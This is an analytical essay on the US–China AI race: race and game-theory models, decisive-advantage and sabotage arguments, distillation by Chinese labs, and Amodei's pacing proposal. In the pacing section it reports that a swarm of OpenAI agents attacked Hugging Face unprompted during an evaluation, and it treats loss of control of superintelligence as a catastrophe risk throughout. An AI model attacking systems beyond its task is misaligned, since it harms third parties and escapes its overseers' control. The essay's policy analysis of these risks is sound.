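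*Racing to the Precipice* models a single race with one winner. In practice, a company that loses the lead in spring may regain it by autumn. Losing once therefore matters less than the model implies, unless being first to some step, such as fully automated AI research, determines who leads afterwards.

The model also leaves out copying, which would shrink a leader's advantage regardless of the follower's own skill. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real copying is slower and less complete, so a lead is still worth having.

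For states, the most serious omission from the Armstrong model is war. A large lead makes the race safer in the model because a distant follower can't win by cutting corners on safety. But a state that can't catch up might sabotage the leader's data centres or attack before the lead becomes permanent. The conclusion that large leads are safe therefore applies better to companies than to states.

### American firms as each other's closest rivals

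The leading American firms are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out about three weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and roughly matched it on Epoch's index, while the best Chinese developers are six or seven months behind.

In the Armstrong model, this means an American rival determines how careful the leader can be. Suppose complete precautions would take a year, *e* = 1, and the leading American firm is one month ahead of another American firm and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The American rival limits the leader to a safety level of one twelfth, or about 8 per cent. If the Chinese developer were the only rival, the limit would be 50 per cent. Removing China from the race would leave the limit at 8 per cent.

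American firms may be less hostile to each other than Chinese developers are to them. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation also works with different values. Each rival then has its own limit, equal to its gap divided by its enmity, and the leader has to stay within the lowest one. With these leads, the Chinese developer would set the lowest limit only if its enmity were more than six times the American rival's. That is possible if American firms care little which of them wins.

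Leading AI firms seem to care a good deal about staying ahead. In December 2025, after Gemini had passed ChatGPT on important tests, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and moved resources from planned products to respond. This shows how quickly a leading firm can react to losing its lead, though it doesn't show that OpenAI reduced its safety work.

OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In it, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. In the Armstrong model, this is a promise to bring *e* close to zero. If every leading firm made such a promise and the others believed it, a firm with even a month's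 lead over its domestic rivals could take nearly full precautions. But each firm would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and would have a strong commercial reason to decide that the rival wasn't.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger at a given speed if they led companies to do more safety work.

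A rule that made all the American firms take the same precautions would not cause any of them to lose its place to another. In the example, they could raise their safety level from 8 to 50 per cent before the Chinese developer could win by cutting corners. This would use up their six-month lead over China, and the calculation assumes that the Chinese developer would not speed up in the meantime.

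## Is racing in a state's own interest?

A government that makes its companies slow down gives up some of its lead over foreign rivals. Many people who worry about AI therefore think their country has no choice but to race. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this view, which it sums up as the claim that "if we don't build it, then they will", with worse results.

Whether a state gains by racing depends on how much winning is worth and how dangerous the race is, so even a completely selfish state could be better off not racing.

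### One game with three answers

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If one wins the race, it scores 10 and the loser scores 2. If both hold back, each scores 7, because they get many of the benefits of AI with little of the danger. If there is a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or the loss of control over a superintelligence, both score 0.

A state that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise wins. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is *q*, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. With *p* at 20 per cent, a state that races alone scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, while the state that holds back scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If both race with *q* at 40 per cent, each scores 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 on average, because 6 is the average of the scores for winning (10) and losing (2). The table gives one state's average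 score at three levels of risk.

| Risk with one racer (*p*) and two (*q*) | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 7 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 40% and 60% | 7 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60% and 90% | 7 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the risks are 20 and 40 per cent, the state should race whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 8 instead of 7 if the rival holds back, and 3.6 instead of 1.6 if the rival races. The rival faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get 3.6 each, though they would have got 7 each if both had held back.

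At 40 and 60 per cent, the state's best choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to hold back. It should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races, as in the earlier example of the security dilemma. It should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 55 per cent likely to do the same.

If the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent when one state races and 90 per cent when both do, a state should hold back even if it knows that its rival is racing. Joining the race would cut the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 40 per cent to 10, and a chance of winning does not justify that.

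With these scores, a state whose rival holds back does better by racing only if *p* is below 30 per cent. A state whose rival races does better by racing only if 1 − *q* is more than a third of 1 − *p*. If *p* is 20 per cent but *q* is 80 per cent, each state wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, and a state gains by convincing the other that it will never back down.

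### Why published games disagree

RAND researchers get a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust from a slightly different game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare two countries that both keep developing AGI but choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first gains *A*, and the other gains *B*. At the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country costs both of them *c* in added danger. Accelerating is then the best choice whatever the rival does if

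(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent, it equals 2. A country would accelerate whatever its rival did if the added danger reduced its payoff by less than 2. If the reduction were larger, the country would keep to a normal pace as long as its rival did.

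In this game, restraint is never a country's best response to an accelerating rival. The rival has already imposed the full cost *c*, so accelerating too adds no danger and improves the country's chance of coming first. The assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger is doubtful, because developers could lose control of the AI in either rushed project. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might add to the risk, and that this could change what the countries choose.

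They also study a longer game in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose accelerating gains a country 1 extra point when AGI arrives but loses it 0.2 points of income in every round when it doesn't. If a country must choose one pace for the whole game, it will match a rival's restraint only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below one in six. At higher chances, the expected gain from accelerating outweighs the lost income. In today's market, faster development probably brings in more money, which gives countries a reason to race even if AGI is far away.

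Roussel and colleagues allow for a catastrophe much worse than defeat. They score a safe win as 1 and a catastrophe as −*C*, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. According to their formulas, if two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part, each state will pause if the other does once *C* reaches about 1.6. A state will pause while its rival races only once *C* reaches about 8.9. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's benefits, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

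A 15 per cent risk can therefore be enough to make restraint in a state's own interest. Someone who thinks human extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good would pause in all these cases. But a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction would set *C* at 0 and race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what a president would do, since setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two of the seven authors on the Roussel paper belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

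These games follow similar logic and differ mainly in the numbers used. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cooperation could become possible once a model includes dangers that build up over time.

### A bigger prize may bring more danger

People who want their country to race usually assume that winning would bring a huge advantage at modest risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these assumptions conflict. If superintelligence improved military power gradually, other states could keep up or interfere before the leader was far ahead. A decisive advantage would therefore require a very sudden jump in capability. But a sudden jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. A system able to defeat another great power's armed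 forces could also threaten the state that built it.

Katzke and Futerman describe three barriers between a state and victory. The state has to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of the superintelligence, and prevent the few people in charge of it from taking over the country. If a state had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting past each barrier, its chance of getting past all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. In the worked game, a government that considered only one of these dangers would put *p* at 20 per cent and race, while one that considered all three would put *p* at 49 per cent and prefer to hold back if its rival did.

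However, the leaders who would gain power might not see a takeover as a catastrophe. If they ignore that danger, *p* falls to 36 per cent in this example. "A state's own interest" is therefore ambiguous, because racing can be a better bet for a country's rulers than for its citizens.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a problem of trust if the chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is more than negligible. But in the worked game, a 20 per cent risk still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a self-interested United States would go ahead.

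They also argue that states could manage with imperfect checks on each other, because shared restraint is so much better than a race. But how much trust a state needs also depends on what it could gain by racing alone. If *q* stays at 60 per cent, the states still get 7 from shared restraint and 2.4 from a race. But if *p* falls from 40 to 31 per cent, racing alone becomes nearly as good as shared restraint, and a state has to be 91 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, up from 55 per cent.

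Rendall and colleagues also describe three dangers of a race: war, loss of control and, instead of a takeover at home, being overtaken. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. A state that starts a race may also provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. At risks of 20 and 40 per cent, it would hope for a payoff of 8 but get 3.6 once the rival responded.

Fear of defeat can still push leaders to accept great danger. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

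In the worked game, this amounts to lowering the loser's score from 2 to 0. A state would then always race against a racing rival, however great the danger, as long as it had some chance of winning. But it would still prefer shared restraint to racing alone if *p* were above 30 per cent. Hating to lose makes a race harder to stop, but it doesn't by itself give either state a reason to start one.

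### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who called for a huge computing build-out, wrote in 2024 that states that get superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". He thought the first state whose AI improved itself could run millions of copies to design weapons and break into enemy networks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that such a state could also neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, for example with a nearly perfect missile defence.

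Aschenbrenner also thought the United States could use part of its lead to make AI safe and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first. It also assumes that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses and would make safety a priority.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last long enough to matter. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also copy a model through distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill its models.

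A government trying to dominate its rivals could block distillation by keeping its best model secret. Its rivals would then have to steal the model or rediscover its methods. Arbel and Tokson think theft is likely, because AI companies' security is often too weak to stop skilled government hackers. But copying still takes time, and the resulting lead could become more valuable if technological progress speeds up. Rendall and colleagues cite a prediction by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

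Even a five-year lead might not be decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. A five-year lead in every technology would be a bigger advantage than one new weapon, but the leading state would still have to turn designs into equipment. Fearon, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, is among the sceptics who stress how long procurement, production and training take. An AI could design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but an army would still need factories to build thousands of them. This objection is weaker for hacking, because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

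Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle, since a first strike has to destroy almost all of them and even one surviving warhead could destroy a city. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads that could reach the attacker, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, three warheads will survive. If the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

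An attack on the rival's command system could disable many warheads at once, so the chances of disabling each one might not be independent. But Arbel and Tokson point out that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to hack. The attacker would also have to deal with the countermeasures Fearon expects, and risk its country's survival on an untested plan.

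Rendall and colleagues reply that humans may be as bad at predicting what a superintelligence could do as gorillas would be at predicting what humans can do. This is a reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. Arbel and Tokson add that a state could keep its advantage permanently only if it conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research, or forced it to submit by threatening annihilation. Even a government that could do any of these things might not be willing to.

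The gap between winning and losing can change the answer as much as the danger does. Suppose the loser soon catches up, so that the winner scores 8 and the loser 6. At the same risks of 20 and 40 per cent that first produced a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 6.4, less than the 7 from shared restraint. If the rival races, holding back is worth 4.8 and joining in is worth 4.2, so the state should hold back whatever its rival does.

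A government that is unsure about the prize can average the two versions. With these numbers, it should always hold back if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is below about 23 per cent. Between 23 and 37.5 per cent, its choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to hold back. Above 37.5 per cent, it faces the prisoner's dilemma again. These thresholds would be higher if, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a decisive prize also made the race more dangerous. A racing state might therefore be acting rationally on a mistaken belief about the prize.

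### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that expects to lose a race might attack the leader before the leader wins. Suppose the follower cannot catch up, and the leader is racing alone with *p* at 20 per cent. If the follower waits, its expected score is 1.6. Suppose also that successful sabotage of the leader's project would return both states to shared restraint, worth 7, while a failed attempt would start a war that leaves both with 0. Sabotage is then the better choice if its chance of success is above 1.6/7, or about 23 per cent. If losing is worth 6 instead of 2, the chance of success must be above about 69 per cent.

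This example overstates what sabotage would achieve, because a successful attack would probably leave the leader angry and ready to start again. But it shows why large claims about what the winner would gain can be dangerous. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear an American project. Arbel and Tokson don't believe the winner would gain a lasting advantage, but they also warn that a threatened state might strike first if it believes the advantage would last.

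Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Each state would know that a bid for dominance would lead its rivals to cripple its AI projects, so none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with hacking and escalate to missile strikes on data centres or chip factories. For deterrence to work, states would have to see a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, and agree on which projects were dangerous enough to attack.

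According to Katzke and Futerman, better security doesn't solve the leader's problem. If rivals can steal the leader's research, they keep up and the leader gains little from racing. If they can't, they have more reason to attack. Moving everything to one well-guarded site would make theft harder but would also give an attacker a single target.

They see three ways for the leader to escape attack, none of them attractive. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. The leader might hide its project, but the data centres it needs use too much power and equipment to hide easily. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have little time for safety.

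There are good reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over AI. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that hacking or bombing a rival's programme might not end it, because the developer could keep copies of its model elsewhere. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless.

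Past attacks on nuclear programmes support some of this doubt. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, since the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war.

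Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is some evidence that racing could lead to war. But the players knew that the technology would work and that no real cities were at risk, so they may have been more willing to fight than real leaders would be.

Leaders have knowingly taken great nuclear risks, though. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* recounts. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. But this would be hard to see from outside, so a government might notice too late or attack on a false alarm.

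A state can also make losing the race less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the worked game, such defences raise the loser's score, which weakens the case both for racing and for attacking a rival that is ahead. These defences would be less effective against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

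## Would rivals overtake a leader that slowed down?

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face over the summer without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies would still train new models, but they would spend longer making each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

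Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would otherwise pull ahead. An American lead of six or seven months is too short for a delay of a year or two. He therefore wants to widen the lead with limits on chip exports, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

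In his 2024 plan, Leopold Aschenbrenner also suggested that the United States could "cash in" a healthy lead for time to work on safety. But he wanted the country to race first and slow down only when AI began to improve itself, while Amodei wants to start slowing now.

### What the argument assumes

If American developers were seven months ahead and stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up in seven months if they advanced as fast as the frontier had been moving. At half that pace, they would need 14 months.

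The same reasoning works for a partial slowdown. If the lead is *L* months, and the leader and follower move at fractions *a* and *f* of the old frontier pace, the follower catches up after *L*/(*f* − *a*) months, provided *f* is larger than *a*. The last column of the table shows how far American progress has fallen behind its old schedule by then, which is the extra time gained for safety.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Months gained for safety |
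|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 100% | 14 | 7 |
| 0% | 50% | 14 | 14 |
| 25% | 50% | 28 | 21 |
| 50% | 50% | never | no limit |

Amodei's rule is exactly right if China keeps up the full pace. In that case, the United States gains seven months no matter how it spreads out its slowdown. If China would manage only half the pace on its own, the rule is too strict, and the United States gains more time by slowing gradually than by stopping.

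tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which rest on its own chips, talent and data, from those it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and espionage. An American slowdown would leave the homegrown part alone but could shrink the rest.

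### How distillation helps a follower

American developers increasingly improve their models with reinforcement learning. They give a model a problem with a checkable answer, let it try many times and reward the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning now takes more than half of their computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

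A follower can avoid some of that cost by sending problems to a finished American model and training its own model to reproduce the answers. A weak model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts needs about 100 tries to produce one good example to learn from, while a strong model that succeeds nine times in ten needs only one or two. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after the model was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model.

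However, developers mostly use copied examples as a starting point, and the big gains in capability come from the reinforcement learning that follows, according to Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), which draws on experience at the AI company Zyphra. A good starting point still saves a lot of time, because a model that already solves some problems gets useful rewards sooner.

### The allegations and the denials

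Most of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from MiniMax and Moonshot, which mainly sought skills in programming and using software tools. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic said five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

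On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

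The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Several leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Ahmed. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique, disputing whether copying is wrong more than whether it happens.

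Anthropic sells a competing product and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation, and outsiders can't inspect its records. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, provides better evidence. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distill other companies' models. He acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind, and he would have had little reason to say so if distillation didn't help.

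### How much progress comes from copying?

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts a 13-month American lead roughly in half, and this is still the best estimate available. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But the institute's figure could be wrong by months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that the institute had little evidence of distillation's effect to work from, such as DeepSeek's experiments.

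Chinese developers would take longer to catch up than the measured lag implies, if the estimate is right. If American companies stopped advancing and blocked all copying, Chinese companies would keep what they had already copied. But using only their own methods, they would need about six months to produce a model as good as their current one, and another seven to match the American one. The copied skills would speed up this work, so catching up would take between seven and 13 months if Chinese developers otherwise advanced at the frontier's previous pace. Tighter chip limits could make it take longer.

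The institute's estimate also suggests that limits on American compute would shorten the American lead less than they seem to. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 13 months, and every doubling adds the same amount, each doubling adds a little over three months. American developers could then give up half their compute and lose about three months of their lead.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let companies keep building models but make them wait longer before releasing each one. If distillation advances Chinese developers by about six months and American companies wait an extra six, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might not change. But it would appear to shrink, because the public wouldn't see the best American models. The rule also wouldn't address dangers that arise before release, such as when OpenAI's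 agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

American companies have begun to restrict copying without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data collected by copiers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that developers who write software with Claude can still see its code and the tools it uses, so a copier can train on those. Resellers in China also offer access through foreign servers.

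If the defences hold and distillation matters as much as these estimates suggest, the lag should grow over the next few generations of Chinese models. Tighter chip rules took effect at nearly the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any increase.

### Published research and open weights

Followers would learn from the leader even if distillation ended. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Once followers know that something works, they know where to use their chips and can avoid many failed experiments, as happened after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

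Training material also gets cheaper for developers who wait. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks used to train models. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell them more widely months later, at much lower prices.

If American developers stopped completely, they would no longer produce most of this new information, but Chinese developers would still learn from each other. They publish many of their methods and most of their weights, so one company's discovery quickly becomes available to the rest. When a leader pauses, followers who share their work have more to build on than a single follower would.

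### What Chinese developers have invented

Much of the original Chinese work makes models cheaper to train or run. A transformer normally compares each token with every earlier one, a process called attention, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. DeepSeek Sparse Attention fully compares each token only with the earlier ones that seem relevant. If it selects 2,000, the last token of a 100,000-token document needs about 2,000 full comparisons instead of 100,000. Chan told Congress that Z.ai and other Chinese developers had adopted the method. Moonshot's own approach combines two forms of attention and handles texts of up to a million tokens.

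DeepSeek has also improved reinforcement learning. Its method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above average, so training makes the model more likely to give them. Earlier methods usually needed a second model to estimate how good each answer was.

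American developers such as Nvidia and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI have also used GRPO to train models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they rely on Chinese methods.

These inventions show that Chinese developers could make progress without American models to copy, though not necessarily as fast. ChinaTalk argues that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, partly because companies with more chips can run more experiments. Chinese companies also publish many of their improvements, so a leader that slowed down could still use them.

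### Drawing level and pulling ahead

Some analysts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can move quickly but never overtakes the boat. Zhang Yiming seems to agree. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that his ban on distillation was reportedly also meant to avoid angering the White House.

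Copying can also determine what a company works on. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The paper compares China's position to the Soviet Union's, where officials ordered engineers to copy American chips exactly and so kept the country permanently behind.

But companies that copy sometimes overtake the leader. Samsung bought the design for a memory chip from the American company Micron in 1983 and was the world's largest maker of such chips within a decade. OpenAI overtook Google using a design that Google had published. Unlike the Soviet chip industry, Samsung could buy the best foreign equipment and had to compete for customers around the world. China's AI companies also face competition, but they are losing access to the best foreign equipment.

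Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding shows that a Chinese model can pass American ones on a particular task. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that, according to the White House, K3's developer, Moonshot, trained it on data taken illicitly from American models. Both claims could be true, because a model can learn basic skills from copied examples and its developer can then improve it through original work.

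Chinese developers would probably slow down as they approached the frontier, since they would have less to copy and would have to explore more dead ends themselves. They wouldn't necessarily stall, because the next improvements might come from applying known methods, such as reinforcement learning, on a larger scale. A follower with enough chips could do that without a new idea.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi likewise doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. He reports that Amodei's follow-up essay still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, but says the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

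### Zilan Qian's reply

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Amodei's condition gives the United States a permanent excuse not to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that America should get further ahead before it could be comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which sets no threshold.

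She argues that people also mistake other Chinese advantages for progress at the frontier. Some of these are inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, while others come after a model is built, such as sales, open-weight releases and wide use. China's surveillance system and huge online platforms are supposed to give its developers more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, and platforms such as WeChat keep out other companies' data collectors. The specialised data needed for reinforcement learning is scarcer still, and Chinese developers buy some of it abroad.

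David Sacks's arguments fit her claim that no lead is enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, he has said that America is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". When Kimi K3 seemed to have almost erased the lead, he cited that as another reason not to slow down. If he favours the same policy with a lead of nine months and a lead of a few weeks, his position doesn't depend on the size of the lead. But one official's remarks can't show how a whole government would behave, and nobody has yet seen how Washington would respond to a two-year lead.

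Her claim that China's other advantages hardly matter is strongest over a short period. More electricity can't replace missing chips, and few researchers would move to China during a one-year pause. Over five or ten years, China's growing chip industry could matter a great deal. Officials may also care about advantages outside frontier AI. If China is better at putting AI into factories and drones, they might want superior models to compensate. That is a reason to value the lead, but it doesn't mean China would overtake the leader in frontier AI.

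Trying to widen a lead can also defeat its purpose. Qian lists faster AI self-improvement among the ways to get further ahead, but that is what Amodei most wants to slow. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies the race model of Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan. In that model, a follower stops racing past a paused leader when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting the follower's chip supply doesn't change that view.

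### When AI speeds up AI research

The calculation so far assumes steady progress, which is doubtful if AI does more and more of the research. A follower could then speed up as it closed the gap. Suppose Chinese developers start seven months behind an American leader that has stopped, and move at half the leader's earlier pace. Halfway to the leader's level, their models become good enough to double the developers' pace. The first half of the gap takes 7 months and the second takes 3.5, so they catch up in 10.5 months instead of 14. They then pass the leader, moving as fast as it did before it stopped.

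Faster research could also give the leader a longer lead. If AI doubled the American pace while China stayed seven calendar months behind, the gap would grow to 14 months of progress at the old pace. If the leader then stopped, a follower still working at the old pace would take 14 months to catch up. But the leader would have stopped later, with a more dangerous AI, and a follower might be able to copy some of what made the leader faster.

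Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese companies think AI self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks copying is more dangerous just before AI research speeds up, because each generation of American models that Chinese developers distill gives them a better base to build on. It notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training.

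The Chinese government could also speed up China's best developer by giving it other companies' chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google, probably the company with the most compute, had about 15 per cent of the world's total and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. China has around a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a project with most of the country's chips would come much closer to Google. At about three months per doubling, the earlier rule, quadrupling one developer's compute would be worth six and a half months, as much as the Institute for Progress thinks distillation is worth now. An American slowdown would therefore be riskiest if it convinced the Chinese government that China could win by combining its projects.

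## Does having few frontier countries make an agreement easier?

Slowing down would be less risky for the United States if China slowed down too. American companies build nearly all frontier models and Chinese companies are closest behind, so a limit on frontier AI might need only two governments to sign it. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, citing the "immense concentration" of the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

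An agreement is more fragile when more states can break it. Suppose each state has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to it, whatever the others do. The chance that all comply is 64 per cent with two states, 33 per cent with five and 11 per cent with ten. In practice, states would react to each other, so one proven violation might end the agreement for everyone.

Each government would also have to control its own companies. The US government would need to restrain a handful of leading developers, while the Chinese government would need to watch dozens.

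### Lessons from nuclear arms control

In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and there was still no international agreement to control it. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mines. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to stop its own programme while its rival was still armed. According to Rendall and colleagues, some writers want a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research, which would probably meet some of the same obstacles.

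A large American lead again made agreement harder in 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union rejected the freeze, which would have kept it behind. The two countries agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

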